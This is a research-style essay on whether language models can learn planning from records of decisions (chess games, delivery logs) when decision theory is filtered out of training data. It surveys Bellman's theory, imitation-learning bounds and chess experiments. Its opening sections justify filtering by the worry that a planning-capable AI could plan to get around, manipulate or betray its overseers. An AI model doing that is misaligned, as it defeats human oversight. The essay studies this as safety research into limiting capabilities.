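# Can a model learn to plan from records of planning when decision theory is left out of its training data?

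## The question and the terms it needs

Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing actions whose effects unfold over several steps. It includes dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by solving the shorter problems within it, and optimal control, which applies similar reasoning to machines and physical processes. It also includes the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies programs that improve their choices through trial and reward. A language model can learn all this the same way it learns organic chemistry or Roman law, by training on text that explains it.

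The developer chooses that text and can use data filtering, which means removing documents or passages from the training data so that a model does not learn what they teach. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering on documents that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons, and *DETER* (2026) uses it as the main baseline for a rival method. A developer could also filter out material on planning. Suppose a company wants a system that only designs proteins. The system does not need general planning ability for that job, and the ability is a worry because a system that can plan in any domain might plan how to get around the people who supervise it. So the company removes the textbooks on dynamic programming, control and reinforcement learning from the data and trains on the rest.

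The remaining data still contains a great deal of planning, such as chess games with commentary, delivery schedules, code that allocates jobs to machines, and stories about people working to get what they want. If a model can learn to decide from such records alone, or even reconstruct the missing theory, the filter achieves much less than the company hoped.

### Where the idea comes from

The nearest published proposals restrict something other than decision theory. In the post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, two researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for more work on advanced AI that does not model people. Their first reason was that people could audit such an AI's work more reliably. If a system designs a city's transit network and human reviewers like the design, their approval is better evidence of its quality when the system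 has no model of what they like. Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that a small design change could turn a system with accurate models of humans into one that manipulates them.

The post doesn't suggest withholding decision theory, but one of its lesser arguments is relevant to records of planning. Training a system to predict people who pursue goals may amount to searching over things that pursue goals themselves, and the system could end up with parts that behave like agents. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this added only a little to the risk.

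Evan Hubinger describes a more concrete version of the restriction, a design called STEM AI. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses tools that inspect its internals to check that it reasons only about those problems. The purpose is again to keep models of humans out. The design does not exclude decision theory, and a corpus of engineering and mathematics would naturally include optimal control.

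*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation in which an audience member asked Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, whether decision theory would count as human modeling, given that it concerns agents in general and not humans in particular. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans, and he feared that a system might be unable to do anything very powerful without it. Shah came closest to the filtering proposal. He said that anyone who wants to exclude all the reasoning a system could use to plan a betrayal of its overseers should probably exclude general agency too, though he would not have put resources into that approach himself. Both men were discussing kinds of reasoning, not kinds of document.

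In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Skladany asks lawmakers to ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, so that models do not learn about loss aversion and other weaknesses that make people easy to manipulate. He concedes that a model might discover the same weaknesses by studying how people communicate, but he still wants the ban. Someone who filters out decision theory must likewise concede that a model might learn the same material from recorded plans, and would want to know how much it could learn that way.

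Limiting knowledge is also only one way to hold back an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines an agent by three properties, which are the ability to gain and use knowledge, ways of acting on the world, and goals that drive its behaviour. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to understand the world as well as possible, but it would have very little ability to act and no goals of its own. The filter takes roughly the opposite approach, restricting what the model knows rather than its goals or its ability to act.

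### Policy, value and search

The core of the theory that the filter would remove can be stated briefly. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) considers processes in which someone makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the state of a system. The number of possible sequences soon grows too large for the obvious method of listing them all, working out what each one returns, and taking the best. On a map with a start, a goal and ten other places, all joined directly to one another, there are 9,864,101 routes from start to goal that visit no place twice.

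Bellman saw that a planner does not need the whole sequence of decisions in advance, only a way to get the next decision for whatever state the system is in. From here on, *policy* means a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. (Bellman first defined it as a sequence of decisions.) The *value* of a situation is the total reward or cost expected from there onward. Bellman's principle of optimality, which connects policy and value, is that after the first step of a best plan, the remaining steps must themselves form a best plan for the situation that step leads to.

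For a shortest route, the principle becomes a single equation. Write V(s) for the lowest possible cost of getting from place s to the goal, and c(s, s′) for the cost of the road from s to a neighbouring place s′. Then

V(s) = min over s′ of [ c(s, s′) + V(s′) ], with V(goal) = 0.

This is the Bellman equation for the problem. To find the value of s, we add the cost of each road out of s to the value of the place where that road ends, and keep the smallest sum. Bellman's *On a routing problem* (1956) deals with road travel, where travel times depend on traffic and road quality as well as distance.

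Take a delivery van that must get from a depot to a goal by way of either A or B. The road from the depot to A costs 2 and the road from the depot to B costs 5. From A to the goal costs 9, and from B to the goal costs 3. Only one road leads on from each stop, so V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 3. At the depot,

V(depot) = min(2 + 9, 5 + 3) = min(11, 8) = 8.

The best route runs through B, although a driver who looked only at the first road would choose A.

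*Search* means considering several options before settling on one. The scheme that *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem* (2012) traces to Ford keeps a provisional distance from the depot to every place. This starts at zero for the depot and infinity for everywhere else, and is lowered whenever a road offers a shorter way. On the delivery map, the scheme can give A a distance of 2 and B a distance of 5, reach the goal through A at 11, and then find the way through B and replace the 11 with 8. It measures distance from the depot, while V measures distance to the goal, but both give the same answer. On the larger map, the scheme needs at most twelve passes over the full list of roads, which avoids comparing nearly ten million routes one by one.

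### What a record of the route leaves out

The van's trip leaves a *behavioural trace*, a record of what a decision maker did that leaves out the theory behind the choices. A *bare trace* holds only states, actions and perhaps the outcome. Here it reads "depot, B, goal", possibly with the total of 8. It omits the road to A and the figure of 11 for taking it.

An *annotated trace* adds comments, move evaluations or reasons, and who supplied them matters. A dispatcher might give a hint by noting that the road beyond A is slow, but a program that attaches the figures "A: 11, B: 8" has already solved the Bellman equation for the learner. A *search trace* goes further and logs both the plan a search procedure chose and the options it considered and rejected. Here it would include the 11 and the point at which 8 replaced it.

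Bellman observed that an optimal policy is enough to compute the values, and that the values are enough to find every optimal policy. But a bare trace of good decisions is not enough to compute the values, the theory's main quantity, because the computation also needs the costs and the full set of available moves, which the trace does not include. A policy also covers every situation, while a single trip shows the decisions at the depot and at B but none at A.

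*Imitation learning*, also called behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the actions in a set of traces. Many different rules predict "depot, B, goal" equally well. To tell some of them apart, raise the cost from B to the goal from 3 to 10. The route through B now costs 15, and the route through A is best at 11. A learner that memorised the route still drives to B and fails. A learner that compares totals switches to A. (Both need to see the new costs, of course. Without them no rule would help.)

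A learner with the wrong rule of always preferring the cheaper last road also switches to A. We can catch this learner with a different change, which leaves the road from B to the goal at 3 and raises the road from the depot to B from 5 to 9.

| Rule the learner has acquired | Original costs | B to goal raised to 10 | Depot to B raised to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go through B | B, pays 8 | B, pays 15 | B, pays 12 |
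| Take the cheaper last road | B, pays 8 | A, pays 11 | B, pays 12 |
| Take the lowest total | B, pays 8 | A, pays 11 | A, pays 11 |

A rule can also be exactly right over a wide range of cases and fail outside that range. One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and a single delicate machine, which may break for good each time it is used. The best policy is to send the machine, at each stage, to the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. A model trained on logs from such mines could learn this ratio and play perfectly, with any amounts of gold, without representing a future state. Bellman then mentions a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro, which proves that the rule is not valid in general for more complicated processes. High scores on many new mines of the familiar type would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned anything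 like dynamic programming.

### Three outcomes, and an experiment to separate them

"Did the model learn to plan?" is too coarse, then, because it covers three different abilities. A model may succeed on cases like those in its records, which for the van means familiar maps with familiar costs. It may show *transfer*, which is success on larger problems, new rules or new domains that the training traces did not cover. It may also be able to state the theory, correctly explaining in general terms why the lowest total is the right thing to compare and how to find it when there are too many routes to list.

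Either of these can exist without the other. A student may write out the Bellman equation and still wrongly send the van to A. *Tacit skill* is the ability to choose well in practice, whether or not the chooser can state the rule. It is a form of what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called knowing how. An experienced dispatcher may have this skill and route vans very well, but explain the routing badly.

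The company with the protein designer should worry about transfer, since it may want a model whose skill is confined to the kind of case in the records. A model that can state the theory has at least undone the filter in the narrow sense of recovering what it removed. The model might also apply the stated method to cases its tacit skill doesn't cover, but that is a further step and would need its own test.

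The ideal experiment trains four models that differ only in their data. One gets theory and traces, one gets only theory, one gets only traces, and one gets neither. Each then takes all three tests. The gap between the traces-only model and the model with neither measures what a model learns from the traces. The gap between the model with both and the traces-only model measures how much ability the filter removes, and if that gap is close to zero on transfer, the filter has failed at its purpose. The theory-only model is included because explicit theory might help little without examples to practise on, in which case removing it would matter less than its content suggests.

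The experimenter has to keep everything else about the four models equal. The models must be the same size and have the same amount of training text, with neutral material replacing the removed text. They also need comparable general knowledge, a condition that *Deep Ignorance* sets for its own filtered models, because a model that has become worse at reading will look worse at planning.

The transfer test depends on knowing which cases are new. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes checking this in chess by replaying every game in its training corpus from the first move and discarding any game that reached a position also found in the later training or test sets. This rules out exact repeats but not positions that differ by one irrelevant pawn, so a serious test of transfer would also change the size of the problem or its rules.

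A model that has never read the words "Bellman equation" cannot produce them on request, but that doesn't show it is ignorant of the idea. To test whether the model can state the theory, the examiner would have to ask in ordinary language how to choose a route when the map has too many to list, and accept any notation that works.

Sorting the documents may be the hardest part. Textbooks on dynamic programming are full of worked examples, which are traces, so the theory-only set must keep the equations and drop the examples. Conversely, code in the trace set may contain theory. A routing program, for example, may include a line that lowers a provisional distance whenever it finds a shorter path, and that line is arguably the theory in executable form. The experimenter has to decide such cases beforehand, because a broad definition of "trace" would let the theory back in and make the filter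 look useless.

A fourth model would be trained on neither records of planning nor decision theory. Bellman found multi-stage decisions in "virtually every phase of modern life", with examples ranging from production lines and the scheduling of patients at a clinic to the stock policies of department stores. If we removed every record of such decisions from ordinary text, along with every story in which somebody pursues a goal, a model could hardly learn to read from what remained. The fourth training set is easy to build in a closed domain such as chess or artificial maps, where the experimenter generates all the data.

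## What formal results say about learning to decide by copying decisions

For each situation in a trace, a model that learns by imitation assigns a probability to every possible action. The penalty depends on p, the probability it gave to the action the demonstrator took. The usual penalty is the logarithmic loss, log(1/p), which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty over all the traces.

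*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats writing as a decision process. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. Next-token prediction is then a special case of behaviour cloning, so theorems about cloning apply to a language model that learns from records of planning, provided their assumptions hold for text.

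### How small errors accumulate

Training scores the model only on situations that the demonstrator reached. In use, the model's own actions help determine the next situation. Suppose a model that imitates a careful driver steers slightly too far to the right. The car is now close to the edge of the road, where the careful driver never was, so the traces contain no example of steering back. The model is more likely to make another error there, which takes the car even further from the situations in the traces.

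Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much this can cost. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the rate at which the learner departs from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations in the demonstrator's own traces. Then

learner's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can affect. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, the maximum possible over that many steps, so it gives no useful guarantee even though the learner agrees with its demonstrator 99 times out of 100.

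The learner's actual loss depends on the consequences of its mistakes. The table assumes an error rate of 0.01 and a demonstrator with zero loss.

| What a mistake does | Extra cost over 10 steps | Extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, after which the learner is back on course | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spoils every step until a second mistake cancels it | 0.5 | 28.7 |
| Spoils every later step, with errors spread evenly | 0.5 | 37.2 |
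| Spoils every later step, with all errors on the first step | 1 | 100 |

The last row reaches the bound. A learner that always gets the first of 100 steps wrong and the other 99 right has an average error rate of 1 per cent, but if the first step is irreversible, it incurs a loss on all 100. Making the task ten times longer multiplies the total loss by ten in the first row and by a hundred in the last.

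*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the condition for the milder, linear growth. The extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. In the first row u is 1. But here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and ordinary cloning does nothing to keep that rate low. The paper's method, DAgger, lets the learner act, has the demonstrator give the right action for each situation the learner reached, adds those actions to the data, and retrains the learner.

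A text corpus doesn't allow this, because nobody can ask the author of a delivery schedule what to do after a mistake the author never made. However, the quadratic bound assumes a single demonstrator, and a corpus has many, of very uneven skill. Beginners' chess games, for example, contain many bad positions and attempts to recover from them. Errors may therefore accumulate more slowly in a model trained on such a corpus than in a copy of one expert, though neither theorem quantifies the difference.

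### When longer tasks need not be harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) avoids quadratic growth in the loss by measuring disagreement over whole traces instead of single steps. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner starts in the same place, the two face the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether we follow the learner or the demonstrator. If the total reward always lies between 0 and R, a disagreement can reduce it by at most R. The expected loss is then at most R times the chance of any disagreement in the whole trace, and the number of steps does not appear in this bound.

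For n traces and a finite set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward lost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Consider a game that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 traces and δ = 0.05. The learner's chance of winning is at most 1.4 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the game lasts 20 moves or 200. (This is a limit on how far the copy falls short, and a copy can sometimes outplay its sources.)

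The earlier bound still holds. If a learner has an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each step, about 63 per cent of its 100-step runs contain a mistake. The new analysis shows that training on enough traces lowers the error rate for whole runs, and that the number of traces needed does not grow with the length of the run.

That holds only if the total reward stays in the same range as the task gets longer. When every step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps and the bound grows linearly. The learner must also share its parameters across steps, as language models do, because learning a separate rule for each step brings back a factor of the length. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of traces needed can grow with the square of the length. A corpus by many authors resembles this demonstrator more than a consistent one.

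Foster and colleagues tested the analysis by having neural networks imitate other networks of the same design. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between copy and original stayed flat or shrank as the task lengthened from 50 steps to 500. The gap widened in a language task, where a small GPT-2 model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute the widening to the expert's policy, which had to become more complex as the sequences got longer, so the learner needed a larger set of candidate policies. Planning is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because a longer plan usually has more unfinished steps to keep track of.

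The assumption that most clearly fails for text is that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. No model of limited size can exactly represent the process that produced all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can then grow with length again. They construct cases where the best available model differs from the source by a small amount over whole sequences, measured by squared Hellinger distance, a standard way to compare probability distributions. In these cases, the model that next-token prediction selects differs by roughly that amount multiplied by the sequence length, up to a ceiling. In the worst case, any training objective that adds up penalties token by token has this problem. A different estimator avoids it in principle, but computing it for a large model is impractical. A particular language model may do much better than these worst cases.

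### Policies that fit the same traces

A copy can also match the original in every recorded situation and still be wrong in others. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example with five places in a row, numbered from −2 to 2. An agent can try to move left or right, and a move off either end leads straight back to 0. Two policies share the goal of keeping the agent close to 0. Under both, an agent that starts at 0 moves right to 1, then left to 0, and repeats this forever. The policies differ at place 2, where one takes the agent back through 1 and the other takes it off the end.

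An agent that starts at 0 never reaches place 2 under either policy, so a trace of ten million steps distinguishes the policies no better than a trace of ten. The agent never visits three of the places, and each has two possible moves, so eight policies fit the trace equally well. With thirty unvisited places, more than a billion policies would fit.

Foster and colleagues give an example in which a single situation would reveal which of two policies the demonstrator follows, but the demonstrator never reaches it. A learner that can steer towards that situation and ask for the right action identifies the policy very quickly, while one that has only the traces gets no information from that situation.

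This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the learner's score on the kind of task the demonstrator performed. The delivery van's three rules all earn the same score on the original map. The guarantee assumes that the model will face tasks from the same source as its traces, so it does not extend to transfer, where a user brings a new kind of problem. There, the model's architecture and training determine which of the policies that fit the traces it follows, and the cloning theorems don't cover that choice.

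More varied records leave fewer decision rules that fit them all. In the van example, trips with other road costs would rule out the two faulty rules, and search traces would help further. A broad corpus may therefore work better than one company's delivery log, but only experiments can show by how much.

### Facts the demonstrator knew

Sometimes the missing information is what the recorded decisions were based on. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) studies language-model agents that learn from an expert with privileged information, and notes that such an expert may choose actions the learner can't predict. Using a larger model doesn't help if its input lacks the reason for an action.

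Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, found a further problem in this situation when a model starts to act. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and the traces record the chosen box and its contents but not what the expert knew. A model of these traces correctly learns that the expert's chosen box always holds the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it doesn't know where the prize is and picks at random. It then predicts with certainty that its box holds the prize, although the true probability is one half.

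The model has treated its own action as evidence about a fact that only the expert knew. The hidden location is a *confounder*, a common cause of two things that appear together in a record, here the choice and the prize. To avoid the mistake, the model must update on the results of its action but not on the fact that it took the action. Statisticians call this treating the action as an intervention.

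The mistake can prevent a model from learning from failure. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, pulling each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the model begins with no preference, happens to pull arm 3, and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so the odds that arm 3 is best should fall to a third. But in the traces, a pull of arm 3 is six times as likely when arm 3 is best. If the model counts its own pull as evidence, the odds double (6 × 1/3 = 2). The probability that arm 3 is best should drop from 1 in 5 to 1 in 13, but the model raises it to 1 in 3.

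The paper includes three twenty-round runs of each method. The model that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a bad arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won only five times. The model that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms, and in the last five rounds of each run it pulled the best one almost every time.

Neither more data nor a more expressive model removes the bias. The solution is again to have the expert supply the right action at each point of the learner's own run, which a corpus cannot provide. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called it an open problem to learn an adaptive policy from recorded demonstrations alone, because the learner would need some hypothesis about what the demonstrators knew.

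The assumption that a record contains everything its author acted on therefore fails for text. How much this matters depends on the domain. In chess, both players see the whole board and the recorded moves are enough to reconstruct it, so little is hidden except the players' intentions. A delivery dispatcher, however, may avoid a road because of a phone call that isn't in the log. The problem also arises only if the model gets feedback from the world as it acts. A model that writes a whole delivery plan without feedback may produce a typical plan, but if it issues the plan one leg at a time and reads the drivers' reports, it can treat its own choice of road as evidence that the road is open. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the observations reveal most of the hidden facts.

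### What broad competence implies

The cloning theorems concern how good a learner trained on traces will be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a capable agent and concludes that it must have learned a *world model*, which here means an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

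The agent in the theorem receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment is finite and fully visible, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.

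The proof recovers the world model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent or watching its environment. Suppose an agent drives a van, and the road from A to the goal is open on some unknown proportion of days. We give the agent two ways to succeed. It can start with its headlights on and succeed if the road is open on at most k of its next 100 attempts, or start with them off and succeed if the road is open on more than k. A capable agent picks the likelier outcome. If it starts with the lights off for every k up to 69 and switches them on from 70, we can infer that the road is open about 70 per cent of the time.

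If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7, goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07, and it shrinks as the agent manages deeper goals. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at goals it must reach in the next step can be optimal even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

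They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model still became more accurate on average as the agents handled deeper goals. Those agents had learned from records of random actions, which show what happens after bad moves as well as good ones. Records of an expert's actions might not have worked as well.

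Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments the agent sees only in part. The first extension matters for language models, which usually produce text by random sampling. This extension requires δ to be below one half, and the error still shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper. Cifuentes also weakens the generality requirement, so the agent only has to handle goals with two alternatives.

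For the company with the filter, the theorem means that a model with broad competence at multi-step goals would also have recoverable knowledge of how its environment responds to actions, however it became competent. The theorem doesn't show that imitation produces such competence. Its main assumption is that the model has a guaranteed success rate over a wide range of goals, and training on a text corpus doesn't provide that guarantee. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false in the world that text describes, where Bellman's mining machine, for example, stays broken once it breaks.

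Knowledge of how the world responds is not decision theory either. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In the van's case, the method recovers the map and the chance that each road is open, but whoever extracts them still needs something like the Bellman equation to work out a route.

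## Experiments with game records, bare and annotated

Chess suits these questions well because a game record contains nearly all the information the players had. The free chess server Lichess publishes about a hundred million games a month, and a program trained on them can earn a rating by playing opponents of known strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent against them, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent. Ratings depend on the server and the pool of opponents, so we can compare them only within one scale.

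### Moves and results only

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on Lichess games from 2023. Each game was a string of moves followed by the result, and the models learned by predicting the next character. The strings contained no board positions, statement of the rules or player ratings, so they were bare traces in the strict sense. The researchers built three training sets, one each from games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500.

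To play, a program picks each move at random according to the model's probabilities. At a *temperature* setting of 1, it uses those probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, it picks the most likely move more and more often.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 played far better than anyone whose games it had copied. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Each rating comes from 300 games against three strength settings of Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

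This is close to the traces-only model of the ideal experiment, since the training data contained no decision theory and no English. It shows that a model can gain real skill from bare records.

### How a copy can outplay the players it copies

Suppose that in some position the players choose the best move with probability 0.4 and each of six other moves with probability 0.1. A perfect copy at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. To apply a temperature T, we raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and the best move now has probability

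0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73.

The model can pick the best move without being told which one it is, as long as more players choose that move than any other. A low temperature works like a vote among the players in which the most common move wins.

Zhang and colleagues prove that copying alone can't give a model a higher average score than the best player it copies when it samples at temperature 1. They assume that every player is equally represented in every position, so the model's average score is the average of the players' scores.

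They also prove that the vote can combine different people's knowledge. Suppose three players are each perfect in a different phase of the game (opening, middle or ending) and choose at random among ten legal moves in the other two. Each player finds the best move 100 per cent of the time in one phase and 10 per cent in the others, an average of 40 per cent if the phases are equally common. In every phase, the copy gives the best move a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4 and each other move less than 0.07. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move throughout the game, which none of the three players could do.

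The vote fails when players make the same mistake. If 40 per cent of them play a tempting blunder, 30 per cent play the best move, and 10 per cent play each of three other moves, lowering the temperature makes the blunder more likely.

| Temperature | Best move when errors are scattered | Best move when many share one error | The shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
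| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is roughly what held back the third model. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random slips. But many players rated 1500 share the same remaining errors, so they don't resemble stronger players who slip at random. To support this, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the recorded moves were in common positions, and found the least variety in the set capped at 1500. But that is a correlation across three data sets. None of the models got much past 1500, so the result could also reflect a limit on what a network of that size can learn from move lists. Training a larger network on the same capped games would help distinguish the two explanations.

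The model also can't simply count votes, because after about fifteen moves almost every game reaches a position that nobody else in the data has faced. It has to estimate how players would vote, which requires some general knowledge of which positions resemble each other. It therefore generalises to new positions within ordinary chess.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. In 100 games played by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The model's agreement with Stockfish's first choice rose only from 23 to 30 per cent. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and the vote mainly removes blunders.

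Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised. Likewise, a model trained on the logs of many delivery-van dispatchers could route vans better than any of them if they make different mistakes, but if they all avoid a good road out of habit, the model will too.

### Move values from a chess engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, reached a much higher standard with a different kind of data. They took only the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with a twentieth of a second per estimate. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and would take a single processor about 24 years.

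The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the board alone. During a game, a short program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value. The network doesn't examine any continuations. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299, which is the better figure to compare with its teacher, Stockfish. With the time limit it had when labelling the data, Stockfish was rated 2713 against programs. A gap of 414 points means Stockfish should score about 92 per cent against the network. On a set of chess puzzles, in which a player must find a forced sequence of good moves, the network solved 95.4 per cent and Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent.

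The network had learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations on positions it had never seen. Memorisation can't explain its results, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, and new games soon reach positions that aren't in that data.

But these records are annotated, and the annotations come from a program rather than from people. Each label is the result of a search, like the "A: 11, B: 8" that a program might attach to the delivery map. The researchers also supplied the remaining step of the Bellman equation, comparing the values and taking the best. The experiment shows that a network can learn the results of a great deal of planning without learning to plan the way the search does, but it provides little evidence about what a model would learn from records of human decisions.

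A filter designed to remove decision theory textbooks would miss a file of 15 billion win percentages from an engine, because the file contains no theory that the filter would recognise. But these labels give the model the quantity that people use the theory to compute, so a developer who wants to keep out planning skill would have to decide separately whether to remove them.

### New positions and new rules

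A network trained on engine choices may have learned only what good moves look like in ordinary games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this on boards unlike any in the training data. They trained a network of the same size on about 525 million of Ruoss and colleagues' positions, each paired with Stockfish's best move. They excluded every position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted to another piece, such as one with three white queens.

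The network chose a legal move in every puzzle of the familiar kind and in 99.6 per cent of puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces. All its illegal moves in the latter involved a pinned piece, one that may not move because it shields its own king. Even on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were legal.

Its choice of good moves carried over less evenly. It completely solved 58.8 per cent of the familiar puzzles and 54.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 56 per cent of positions from ordinary games, about 30 per cent of positions with an excluded combination, and 2 per cent of positions on the boards full of knights. Agreement with Stockfish is a harsh measure when several moves are equally good, as is probably the case for a player with fifteen knights, so whole games are more informative.

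Mészáros and colleagues ran a tournament in each of three games, in which the network played five weak settings of Stockfish or of a version adapted to other rules. They also let the network play on Lichess, which rates players separately for each game.

| Game | What is different | Place among six players | Legal moves in the tournament | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Nothing | 3rd | 99.9% | 1550 |
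| Chess960 | The pieces behind the pawns start in a random order | 5th | 99.4% | 1571 |
| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture all of them | 6th | 96.0% | 1178 |

In Chess960 the goal and the moves of the pieces stay the same, and the network can see nearly everything it needs on the board. A planner that works out consequences should therefore play almost as well as in standard chess. Stockfish, which searches the same way from any starting position, outperformed the network in Chess960 at two settings that the network had beaten in standard chess. On Lichess, however, the network did about as well in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that its opponents there, many of them human, also rely on familiar patterns and openings and lose that advantage in Chess960.

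Horde is a less fair test, because the network receives only the board, which doesn't indicate that Black now wins by capturing every pawn. The network still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces also helps in ordinary chess. It won 31 of 250 as White.

These results fit the suspicion that imitation teaches local rules more readily than a method for working out consequences. The network had learned rules for how the pieces move and could apply them to unfamiliar boards, but its strategy depended more on how closely a position resembled those in the data. Some of the weakness may come from the training target, since this network was trained only on the best move in each position and not on the value of every alternative.

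### Comments in words

Ordinary text contains people's comments on games but few tables of win percentages. In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy (2019) made an early attempt to learn from such comments. They started with about 300,000 commented moves from an online chess forum and trained one classifier to find comments on the quality of a move and another to judge whether those comments were favourable. Ordinary sentiment software makes mistakes here because "an attack on the queen" sounds bad but is usually good for the attacker. After filtering, and after adding data from other sites, they had about 15,000 moves.

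A second network then learned to predict whether a commentator would approve of a move, given the board before and after it. The researchers combined this network with a standard search procedure that looked one move ahead. The resulting program won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random, with Stockfish evaluating who was ahead after 40 moves. It also won two games against an implementation of DeepChess, an earlier learned chess program, which likewise looked only one move ahead.

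This is very weak chess, though the data set was tiny. It's also a narrow test of commentary, because the method reduces every comment to "good" or "bad" and discards the reason. That leaves a human version of the engine's label, which is much rarer and less accurate.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, included the reasons for moves in their training data. Their data set, MATE, has about a million positions, each with two candidate moves, one of which the chess engine Stockfish rates as clearly better. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, to pick the better move, a task on which guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

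| Text supplied with each move | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| A strategic comment | 89.7% |
| A short line of likely moves and its outcome | 94.6% |
| Both | 95.2% |

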